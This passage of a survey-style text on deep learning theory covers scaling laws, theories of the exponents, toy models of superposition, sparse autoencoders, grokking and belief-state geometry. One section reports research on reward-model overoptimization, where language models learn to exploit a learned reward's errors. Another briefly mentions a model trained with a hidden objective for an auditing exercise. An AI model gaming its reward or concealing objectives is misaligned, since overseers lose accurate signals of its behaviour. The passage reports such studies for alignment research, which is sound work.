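where E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the costs of having too few parameters and too little data. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With the fitted values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is about 0.46.

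All three estimates imply that parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate, each by about 3.2 times when computation grows tenfold. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3's training computation would have been better used on a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens.

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla using about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. The fitted constants show where the two models differ.

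| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

Gopher had so many parameters that its limited size added little to its prediction error, while its shortage of data added four times as much. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. It also needed less computing power to run.

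The correction also contained small errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed part of the data and found the published uncertainty ranges implausibly narrow. Their refitted constants give an exponent of 0.51, closer to the other two estimates. Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), altered the parameter counts used in the analysis and found that its main results held despite sizable errors.

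Researchers still disagree about which formula best predicts the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits formulas at one ratio of tokens to parameters and tests their predictions at other ratios. On average, the 2020 formula explained 50 percent of the variation in loss and the Chinchilla formula 78 percent, although part of the gap arose because the fitting program left certain constants at their starting values. But *Skaling* (2026) restores to the Chinchilla formula the 2020 idea that model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, this cut the error by about two thirds for models larger than those in the fit, though it barely helped with the most distant predictions.

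### Why the two estimates differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy with the 2020 study to its learning-rate schedule, but two studies published in 2024 found that the schedule hardly mattered. The learning rate, or step size, normally shrinks during training, and the 2020 study had planned one long schedule for every run. Hoffmann and colleagues reasoned that short runs looked worse than they should have because researchers judged the models before the small final steps that would have improved them. The explanation was plausible, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of it.

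Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how researchers counted parameters. A language model has a table of embeddings that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N because the loss then followed a cleaner trend across networks of different depths. The omission matters little for a model with a billion other parameters, because the embeddings are less than 5 percent of the total. But they are about half of the total at 10 million other parameters, and about 80 percent at one million.

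Pearce and Song adjusted the Chinchilla formula to exclude embedding parameters and used it to generate artificial training curves over the range of model sizes in the 2020 study. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used, although the underlying formula implies about 0.5. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

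The same choices explain why the two studies disagree about how quickly loss falls with computation. In the 2020 study, loss fell with computation to the power 0.057 before a correction for batch size. In the Chinchilla formula, the power is between 0.155 and 0.178, but it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor E. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings and the floor and used only small models, they got 0.066 to 0.069 from the Chinchilla data.

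Porian and colleagues used more compute, training over 900 models to reproduce the 2020 setup and then correct it step by step. They started from the 2020 exponent of 0.88, the value before the adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

| Change, added to those above | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
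| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Leaving out the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, understated the computation by about 10 percent for larger models and 90 percent for the smallest, so small models seemed to need much less computation than they did. The warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have finished training before the warmup ended, but they needed extra data to get through it. The amount of data therefore hardly had to grow with larger computation budgets, and nearly all the extra computation seemed best used to train larger models.

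The last row has no learning-rate decay, yet it agrees with Chinchilla's exponent, so the schedule cannot be the main cause. Porian and colleagues also found that very small batches hurt performance, whereas under the critical-batch theory, any batch below the critical size is equally efficient per example. Their largest model had only 901 million parameters, but the problems they identified are worst at small scale.

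Leaving out the embeddings was a typical physicist's choice because it made the law simpler. The law closely described the models OpenAI had trained, but it made poor predictions for models a hundred times larger.

### Rival explanations of the exponents

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law and hoped someone would find the statistical mechanics underlying them. Several groups have tried, but they disagree even about where the power laws come from.

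In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan related the scaling exponent to the geometry of the data. A photograph of a face contains millions of numbers, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as pose and lighting. If the data vary in d independent ways, a network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into roughly N cells, each with a width s proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network makes a straight-line approximation within each cell, its error is proportional to s² and its squared error to s⁴, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would mean that language has about 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in small networks that learned to copy other networks, where they could choose d, which is not possible with English.

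Yasaman Bahri, Kaplan and colleagues extended this in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). They called the geometric case resolution-limited, because more parameters or data let the network resolve finer detail. In the variance-limited case, the network is already close to what it would learn from unlimited data, and the remaining excess loss comes from random differences between training sets. This excess shrinks as 1/D regardless of the subject matter. By a similar argument, it shrinks as 1/width for very wide networks with fixed data. Both cases apply to data and to network size, which makes four regimes. The small exponents of language models belong to the resolution-limited regimes.

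*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully, uses random matrix theory to solve a model that produces a scaling law. The network is linear apart from a fixed random layer. The data vary most in a few directions and progressively less in the others, with the variance in direction i proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The network can learn roughly as many directions as it has features or examples, whichever is fewer. If that number is n, the variance it misses is proportional to n^(−α), which is the scaling law. When either features or examples are the limit, adding more of the other doesn't help, so both should grow together. The exponent comes directly from how the variance in the data falls off, and the model doesn't explain why language should follow this pattern.

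Another explanation is that a network learns many separate skills. Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), assumed that the k-th most common skill is useful in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and that networks learn common skills first. The network learns each skill suddenly, but the average over thousands of skills is a smooth curve. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. Rare skills also need enough examples, which makes the exponent for data α/(1+α). The 2020 parameter exponent of 0.076 therefore implies a data exponent of 0.071, but the measured value was 0.095. Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies 0.25, closer to the measured 0.28.

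Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that the loss comes from interference between features that share dimensions. Two random directions in a space of width m have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so with many overlapping features the loss falls roughly as 1/m, almost regardless of how common each feature is. They found that the loss fell at nearly this rate with width in several families of open language models. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as m³, so the exponent for parameters is about one third, again close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

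A theory with an adjustable dimension or spectrum can match almost any measured exponent, so calculating the exponent from the text before training anything would be a much stronger test. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues did this in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (2026), for the case where data are the limit. They measured the correlation between tokens in a text, which falls with the distance n between them as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it, which falls toward its minimum as n^(−γ). In a sample of D tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√D, so a model can only learn real correlations out to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The excess loss should therefore fall as D^(−γ/(2β)). This prediction has no adjustable constants, and it matched the results for small transformers trained on children's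 stories and on Wikipedia articles.

In *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maissam Barkeshli, Alberto Alfarano and Andrey Gromov (2026) present evidence that scaling laws can arise without a power law in the data. They trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of points, and the loss followed a power law even when the correlations in the walks did not. They also trained on text from progressively simpler language models and saw the exponents change steadily. Cagnetta's formula may still be right for ordinary text, but something else must produce the power law in the random walks. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the open problems of deep learning theory.

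### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Researchers have also used scaling laws to study an alignment problem. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, and with enough optimization the language model learns to exploit the errors.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. They measured the amount of optimization as d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers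 have moved from its original ones.

For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α measures the initial gain and β measures how quickly exploitation of the errors sets in. Both formulas rise, peak and fall, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among more would make the chosen answer worse. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models allowed more optimization before the decline.

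This was useful because it turned a general worry into a curve that developers could extrapolate. But the stand-in for human judgment was a neural network, and it may have made some of the same errors as the models it trained. The curves also describe average reward, so developers can learn little from them about rare but serious failures.

### What the loss does not predict

OpenAI fitted a power law with a minimum loss to the results of small models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was accurate even though the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI also forecast some results on programming problems but reported that other abilities remained hard to predict.

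The loss is an average over every token, so it barely changes when a model suddenly learns to add three-digit numbers, as in Amodei's example, because this improves its predictions on only a tiny fraction of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smoothly improving loss could hide such sudden gains in ability. They compared it to economic growth, whose smooth curve does not show which inventions produced it.

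Loss is an even weaker guide to a model's values. It measures how well the model predicts text, including text that is false or malicious. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked models questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful because they had learned the misconceptions better. Companies have since used further training to change how models answer such questions, but the scaling laws for predicting text do not cover that training.

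### Scaling in 2026

Developers no longer aim for the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company pays for training once but pays for computation every time someone uses the model, so it can save money by training a smaller model on more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the cost of using the model. In 2024, Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

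Longer training needs more text, and good text is limited. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn fellow physicists that shortages of data or computation break the idealized conditions behind the scaling laws.

Much of the additional computation now goes into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and into letting the model reason for longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily each time either kind of computation was multiplied by a constant factor. Such a curve must eventually flatten, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement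 learning and fitted S-shaped curves instead of power laws. They found that some design choices raised the level at which performance flattened out, while others only made training reach it sooner.

Sutskever and Amodei were both behind the original decision to build larger models, but they now disagree about scaling. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI had returned to an age of research. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that reinforcement learning was producing the same kind of steady gains that larger language models had produced before. Each view also suits the speaker's company. Sutskever runs a small laboratory that cannot outspend its rivals, while Anthropic has to persuade investors to pay for ever more computing power.

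## Toy models and synthetic tasks in interpretability

Scaling laws predict a network's loss, but they don't explain what the network stores or how it computes. Researchers study those questions with toy models. Some are very small networks, and others are ordinary networks trained on artificial data whose structure the researchers know exactly.

In physics, a good toy model isolates one phenomenon, has few adjustable quantities, and makes a prediction that physicists can check in a real system. The Ising model of magnets meets all three conditions. Simon and colleagues cite the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator, an idealized weight on a spring, as simple cases that taught physicists about much larger classes of systems. Toy models of neural networks usually meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder because nobody knows in advance which details of a language model are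 safe to leave out.

### Two features in one dimension

Interpretability would be easier if each neuron in a network represented one feature, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested one explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The physicists Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei were among the paper's 16 authors.

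The toy network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the input, and its transpose Wᵀ expands the result. b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The researchers control how often each feature is active and its importance, which is how heavily its squared error counts in the loss. An inactive feature is zero, and an active one takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features that are rarely active are called sparse.

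The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p. One option is to store the first feature perfectly, with W = [1, 0], and always guess the average value p/2 for the second. The loss is then the variance of the second feature:

p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to give the features opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, so that the stored number is x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, this number is positive, the first output is correct, and ReLU correctly sets the second to zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the two outputs together cost

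p²/3

Overlapping is better whenever p is below 4/7, even before any further tuning of the weights.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss when one feature is dropped | Loss when the two overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature's error is weighted I times as much as the first's, with I below 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of p = 4I/(5I + 2), or 0.16 when I is 0.1. The ReLU is essential because without it, a single active feature would produce a negative number in the other feature's output, so overlap would cause an error whenever either feature was active.

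Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. The networks dropped the extra feature, overlapped it with another feature or gave it the whole dimension in roughly the regions that the calculation predicts. The boundaries between these regions were sharp. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the case without biases exactly and found that when both features are important and often active, the network may instead store them in the same direction and fail to distinguish them. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reproduced the diagrams but found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. The location of the boundaries therefore depends on the network's design, but the trade-off between storing more features and keeping them distinct is more general.

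### Polygons and repelling charges

With more features, the overlapping directions formed regular shapes. Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

To study larger cases, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

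Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the vector for feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one. A feature that shares a dimension with one other feature pointing the opposite way has D = 1/2. The measured values clustered at 1/2 for these pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons, and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which have eight corners.

These shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves to minimize their energy. If every stored feature's direction has length one and the biases are zero, only the interference part of the loss can still change, and it grows as two directions get closer together. Training then spreads the directions apart as repulsion spreads electrons. The analogy is imperfect because electrons repel each other at any distance, whereas ReLU removes the interference between directions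 at least 90 degrees apart when only one feature is active.

Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably carry over to real networks, but called some of the geometry "too elegant to be true". Real features differ in importance and often occur together, which distorts the shapes. Making one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others collapsed the pentagon into two opposite pairs and dropped the rare feature. Later uses of the model include a Bayesian analysis of its phases and the account of scaling exponents in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. That paper also found that weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, controls how much the features overlap.

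### Sparse autoencoders

The toy model led researchers to expect that a real network's activations would be sums of a few directions, drawn from a much larger set. Elhage and colleagues suggested recovering the directions by sparse coding, a method that neuroscientists had applied to natural images in the 1990s. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes an activation vector x from the model and calculates

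f = ReLU(Vx + c), x̂ = Uf + d

where V, c, U and d are adjustable. The list f is many times longer than x. Training minimizes |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ, in which the second term keeps most of the entries of f at zero. Each column of U is then a candidate feature direction.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which were much easier to interpret than the neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues used it to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers set it to a high value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that at least some features are directions, and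 that those directions affect the model's behavior.

But the reconstructions lost a lot of information. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same Llama 3 activations from different random starts shared only about 30 percent of their features. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) obtained similar interpretability scores from trained transformers and transformers with random weights, so a feature with a plausible label need not be part of a learned computation.

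Practical tests of sparse autoencoders were also disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, compared them with simpler classifiers on more than 100 datasets, including some with scarce or mislabeled data, and found no consistent advantage. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported that a plain linear classifier detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team made autoencoders a lower priority. Autoencoders remained useful for exploration, when researchers do not know what they are looking for. In an Anthropic exercise the same month, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model, some with the help of autoencoders.

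These failures are evidence against the assumption that a model's activations break down neatly into a list of independent features, each with one direction. Researchers built that structure into the toy data. Superposition is a weaker assumption, and the failures do not refute it.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found a clear exception in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months. No single direction can represent a circle, and a sparse autoencoder splits it into several features. When the researchers moved a Mistral or Llama activation around the circle, the model accordingly changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Similar circles had already appeared in toy networks trained on arithmetic.

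### Grokking on modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small transformers trained on such tasks quickly memorized their training examples, then, after far more training, suddenly began to answer new ones correctly. The researchers called this grokking.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) proposed an effective theory. All six authors, including Max Tegmark, worked in MIT's physics department. Their toy network assigns each number an adjustable vector, adds the vectors of the two inputs, and passes the result to a decoder that produces the answer. Suppose the network has learned from the training data that 6 + 8 = 14. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, which means the four vectors form a parallelogram, the decoder receives the same input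 for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8. It then gives the right answer for 5 + 9, even though that sum was not in the training data.

Liu and colleagues ignored the decoder and assumed that training pulls the vectors toward such parallelograms. Their effective loss is

ℓ = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² / Σ|Eₖ|²

with the average taken over pairs of training examples that have the same sum. Each pair gives one linear equation. With enough equations, the only solution places all the numbers at equal steps along a line, and the network can then do every sum. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that this would happen once the training set contained about 40 percent of the possible sums. Trained networks showed a threshold at about the same place.

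The theory was less exact about timing. It correctly predicted that networks generalize sooner with more data, but its predicted number of steps matched experiments only roughly. Liu and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Grokking appeared at settings between those that led to prompt generalization and those that led to permanent memorization, which suggested that it comes from poorly chosen settings. In a transformer, randomly switching off units during training removed the delay. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking in a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

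Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm of one such network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It works as follows:

1. It converts each input a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
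2. It combines the two points, using the trigonometric identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which amounts to adding their angles.
3. For every possible answer c it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

With a single circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer scores highest on every circle, while the runner-up changes from circle to circle.

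Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 percent. They also tracked the circuit during training.

| Training passes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorizes the training examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circles form, but accuracy on new examples stays low |
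| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorized answers, and accuracy on new examples jumps |

The sudden jump therefore followed thousands of passes of gradual progress that the ordinary test score did not show. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might also develop before it is visible. But Nanda and colleagues could measure the progress only because they already knew the final algorithm, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

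### More than one algorithm, and more than one theory

Other networks solve the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes another, the Pizza. The researchers found it in transformers whose attention, the mechanism that combines information from different inputs, they had fixed at a constant value. These networks average the two points on the circle and determine which slice contains the midpoint. When the two inputs are almost opposite, the midpoint lies near the center and a single circle often fails, so the network uses several circles. In one such network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the outputs on each circle, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

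*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical groups (sets with an operation that combines two elements), such as the rearrangements of five objects. Its proposed algorithm again used generalized trigonometric functions, but networks with different random starts learned different components. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and argued for a different algorithm based on subgroups. So researchers can disagree about how a network works even when it is tiny and they know the task completely.

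The cause of the delay is also in dispute. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the generalizing circuit does not, so there must be a critical dataset size at which both need weights of the same size. This led to the new prediction that a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size, and experiments confirmed it. But *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found delayed generalization in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no circuits, so competing circuits cannot be the only cause. Grokking also depends on the task. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), it became weaker as the count of numbers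 the networks had to add at once rose from two to five.

The circles carried over to real language models better than the delay did. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models appear to add using a version of the Clock. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a messier method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one set of features estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. Researchers had learned from the toy network what kind of structure to look for, but not the complete method.

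### Predicting a fractal

In the arithmetic cases, researchers trained a network and then worked out what it had learned. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues instead predicted a shape before looking for it. Riechers is a theoretical physicist who had worked on computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to describe what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future.

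Their data came from a machine with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a letter, which matches the new state 85 percent of the time. An observer who sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities together are called a belief state. An observer who starts with no information and sees the letter A should assign probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 to states A, B and C. If the next letter is B, the probabilities become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

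Since the three probabilities add up to one, every belief is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next letter, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the predicted beliefs. The fractal appeared in that plane and became sharper during training.

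This result has a simpler explanation, because in the three-state machine the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief exactly, so any network that predicts well must contain the same information in some form. The researchers tested this objection with a second process, which emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer must remember the first to predict the third. The transformer still distinguished histories that give the same probabilities for the next bit, although the predicted geometry appeared only when the researchers combined activations from several layers.

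Later studies have made the predictions more detailed. Attention processes earlier letters in parallel, whereas Bayes' rule updates a belief one letter at a time. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues used this difference in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) to calculate the distorted fractals that should appear in the middle of the network. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2026) examines data generated by several independent processes. A joint belief about five three-state machines takes 242 numbers to describe, but five separate beliefs take only 10, and transformers tended to learn the separate form.

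This case gives the most precise prediction of the four, but it is also the hardest to apply to real language models. The calculation requires the exact process that generated the data. Nobody knows that process for English text, so there is no predicted shape to compare with a language model's activations.

### Synthetic biographies

*Physics of Language Models* is a series of studies by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a computer scientist at Meta, with Yuanzhi Li and others. The researchers borrow their method from physics, training standard language models from scratch on synthetic data and changing one condition at a time, which is impossible with a finished commercial model and text from the internet.

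In *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can memorize a text completely and still be unable to use the facts in it. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work, and then on questions about half of them. When every biography appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce it but correctly answered only about 10 percent of the questions about the other half. With five differently worded versions of each biography, and the sentences in varying order, accuracy was about 97 percent.

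Artificial facts also have a known information content. Each invented person's attributes are chosen at random from lists of known length, and together they amount to about 48 bits. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used this to calculate how much information models of different sizes had stored. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

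The figure depends on what researchers count. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two results need not conflict, because storing raw strings is different from storing facts that a model can recall from a name. Neither figure applies directly to a commercial model, whose training text repeats some facts millions of times and others once.

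The advice about rewording carried over to ordinary text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tested it in 2025 while developing its Kimi K2 model. Training on ten different rewritings of a text gave about 29 percent accuracy on a test of factual questions, compared with about 24 percent for ten repetitions of the original. The gain is much smaller than in the synthetic experiment, as one would expect, because ordinary text already states many facts in several wordings.

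### Does the designer choose the answer?

Critics of this kind of research often object that the designer decides the result in advance. Elhage and colleagues, for example, trained a network on data built from sparse, independent features and found that it stored such features. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that the field relied too heavily on small problems that suited its methods. A method that works on these problems may fail on a language model, as sparse autoencoders partly did, because of complications that the small problems left out.

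The usual reply is that the designer chooses the task, but the trained network can still solve it in an unexpected way. Nobody designed the pentagons, the Pizza algorithm or the long period in which a network has nearly learned addition but still fails the test. This is a good defense of toy models as a source of hypotheses, but only an experiment on a larger network can show whether a particular hypothesis holds there.

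Some researchers have gone on to do such experiments. Tanaka, in *Natural Science of Artificial Intelligence for Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient AI*, describes an image generator that learned from pictures of simple objects varying in shape, size and color. It had seen only some combinations and learned the others in order of how many properties differed from the training examples. His explanation is that a combination works only when every part of it does. If the network learns each part with probability p per step, the chance that it has learned all n parts after t steps is

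(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, one part reaches an even chance of being learned after 69 steps, but three together take 157. Tanaka then tried photographs of faces labeled by smile, gender and hair color, and the combination with the underrepresented gender again came last. The order held even though the formula assumes that the network learns each part independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true of faces.

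Toy models are also useful for testing interpretability methods, because the right answer is known. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed splitting a network's weights, instead of its activations, into separate mechanisms, and first checked that their method could recover the known features in the superposition model. Passing such a test is weak evidence that a method will work on a language model, but a method that fails is unlikely to do better on a larger model.

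Researchers can misread a network with the wrong tool even when they know its task. After Nanda's work on addition, other researchers concluded that networks multiply modulo a prime by a less interpretable algorithm, because their analysis showed a jumble of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Analysis with waves based on these exponents showed that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 uses a few clean frequencies and the same clock algorithm as networks trained on addition. Researchers would not have known which other waves to try in a language model.

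## Infinitely wide networks and effective theories of deep learning

Toy models simplify a network by making it small or its task artificial. Physicists also simplify networks by treating them as infinitely large, just as they derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many molecules. They can calculate the pressure of a liter of air without following each of its about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, because the pressure averages over so many collisions that random fluctuations change it by only about one part in 10¹¹.

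The units in a layer average out in the same way, though less completely. In a layer of N units, the random fluctuations of an average are about 1/√N of its size, or 3 percent for 1,000 units. Theorists therefore first solve the problem for infinite N, where the fluctuations disappear, and then calculate corrections for real networks.

### Signals in a random network

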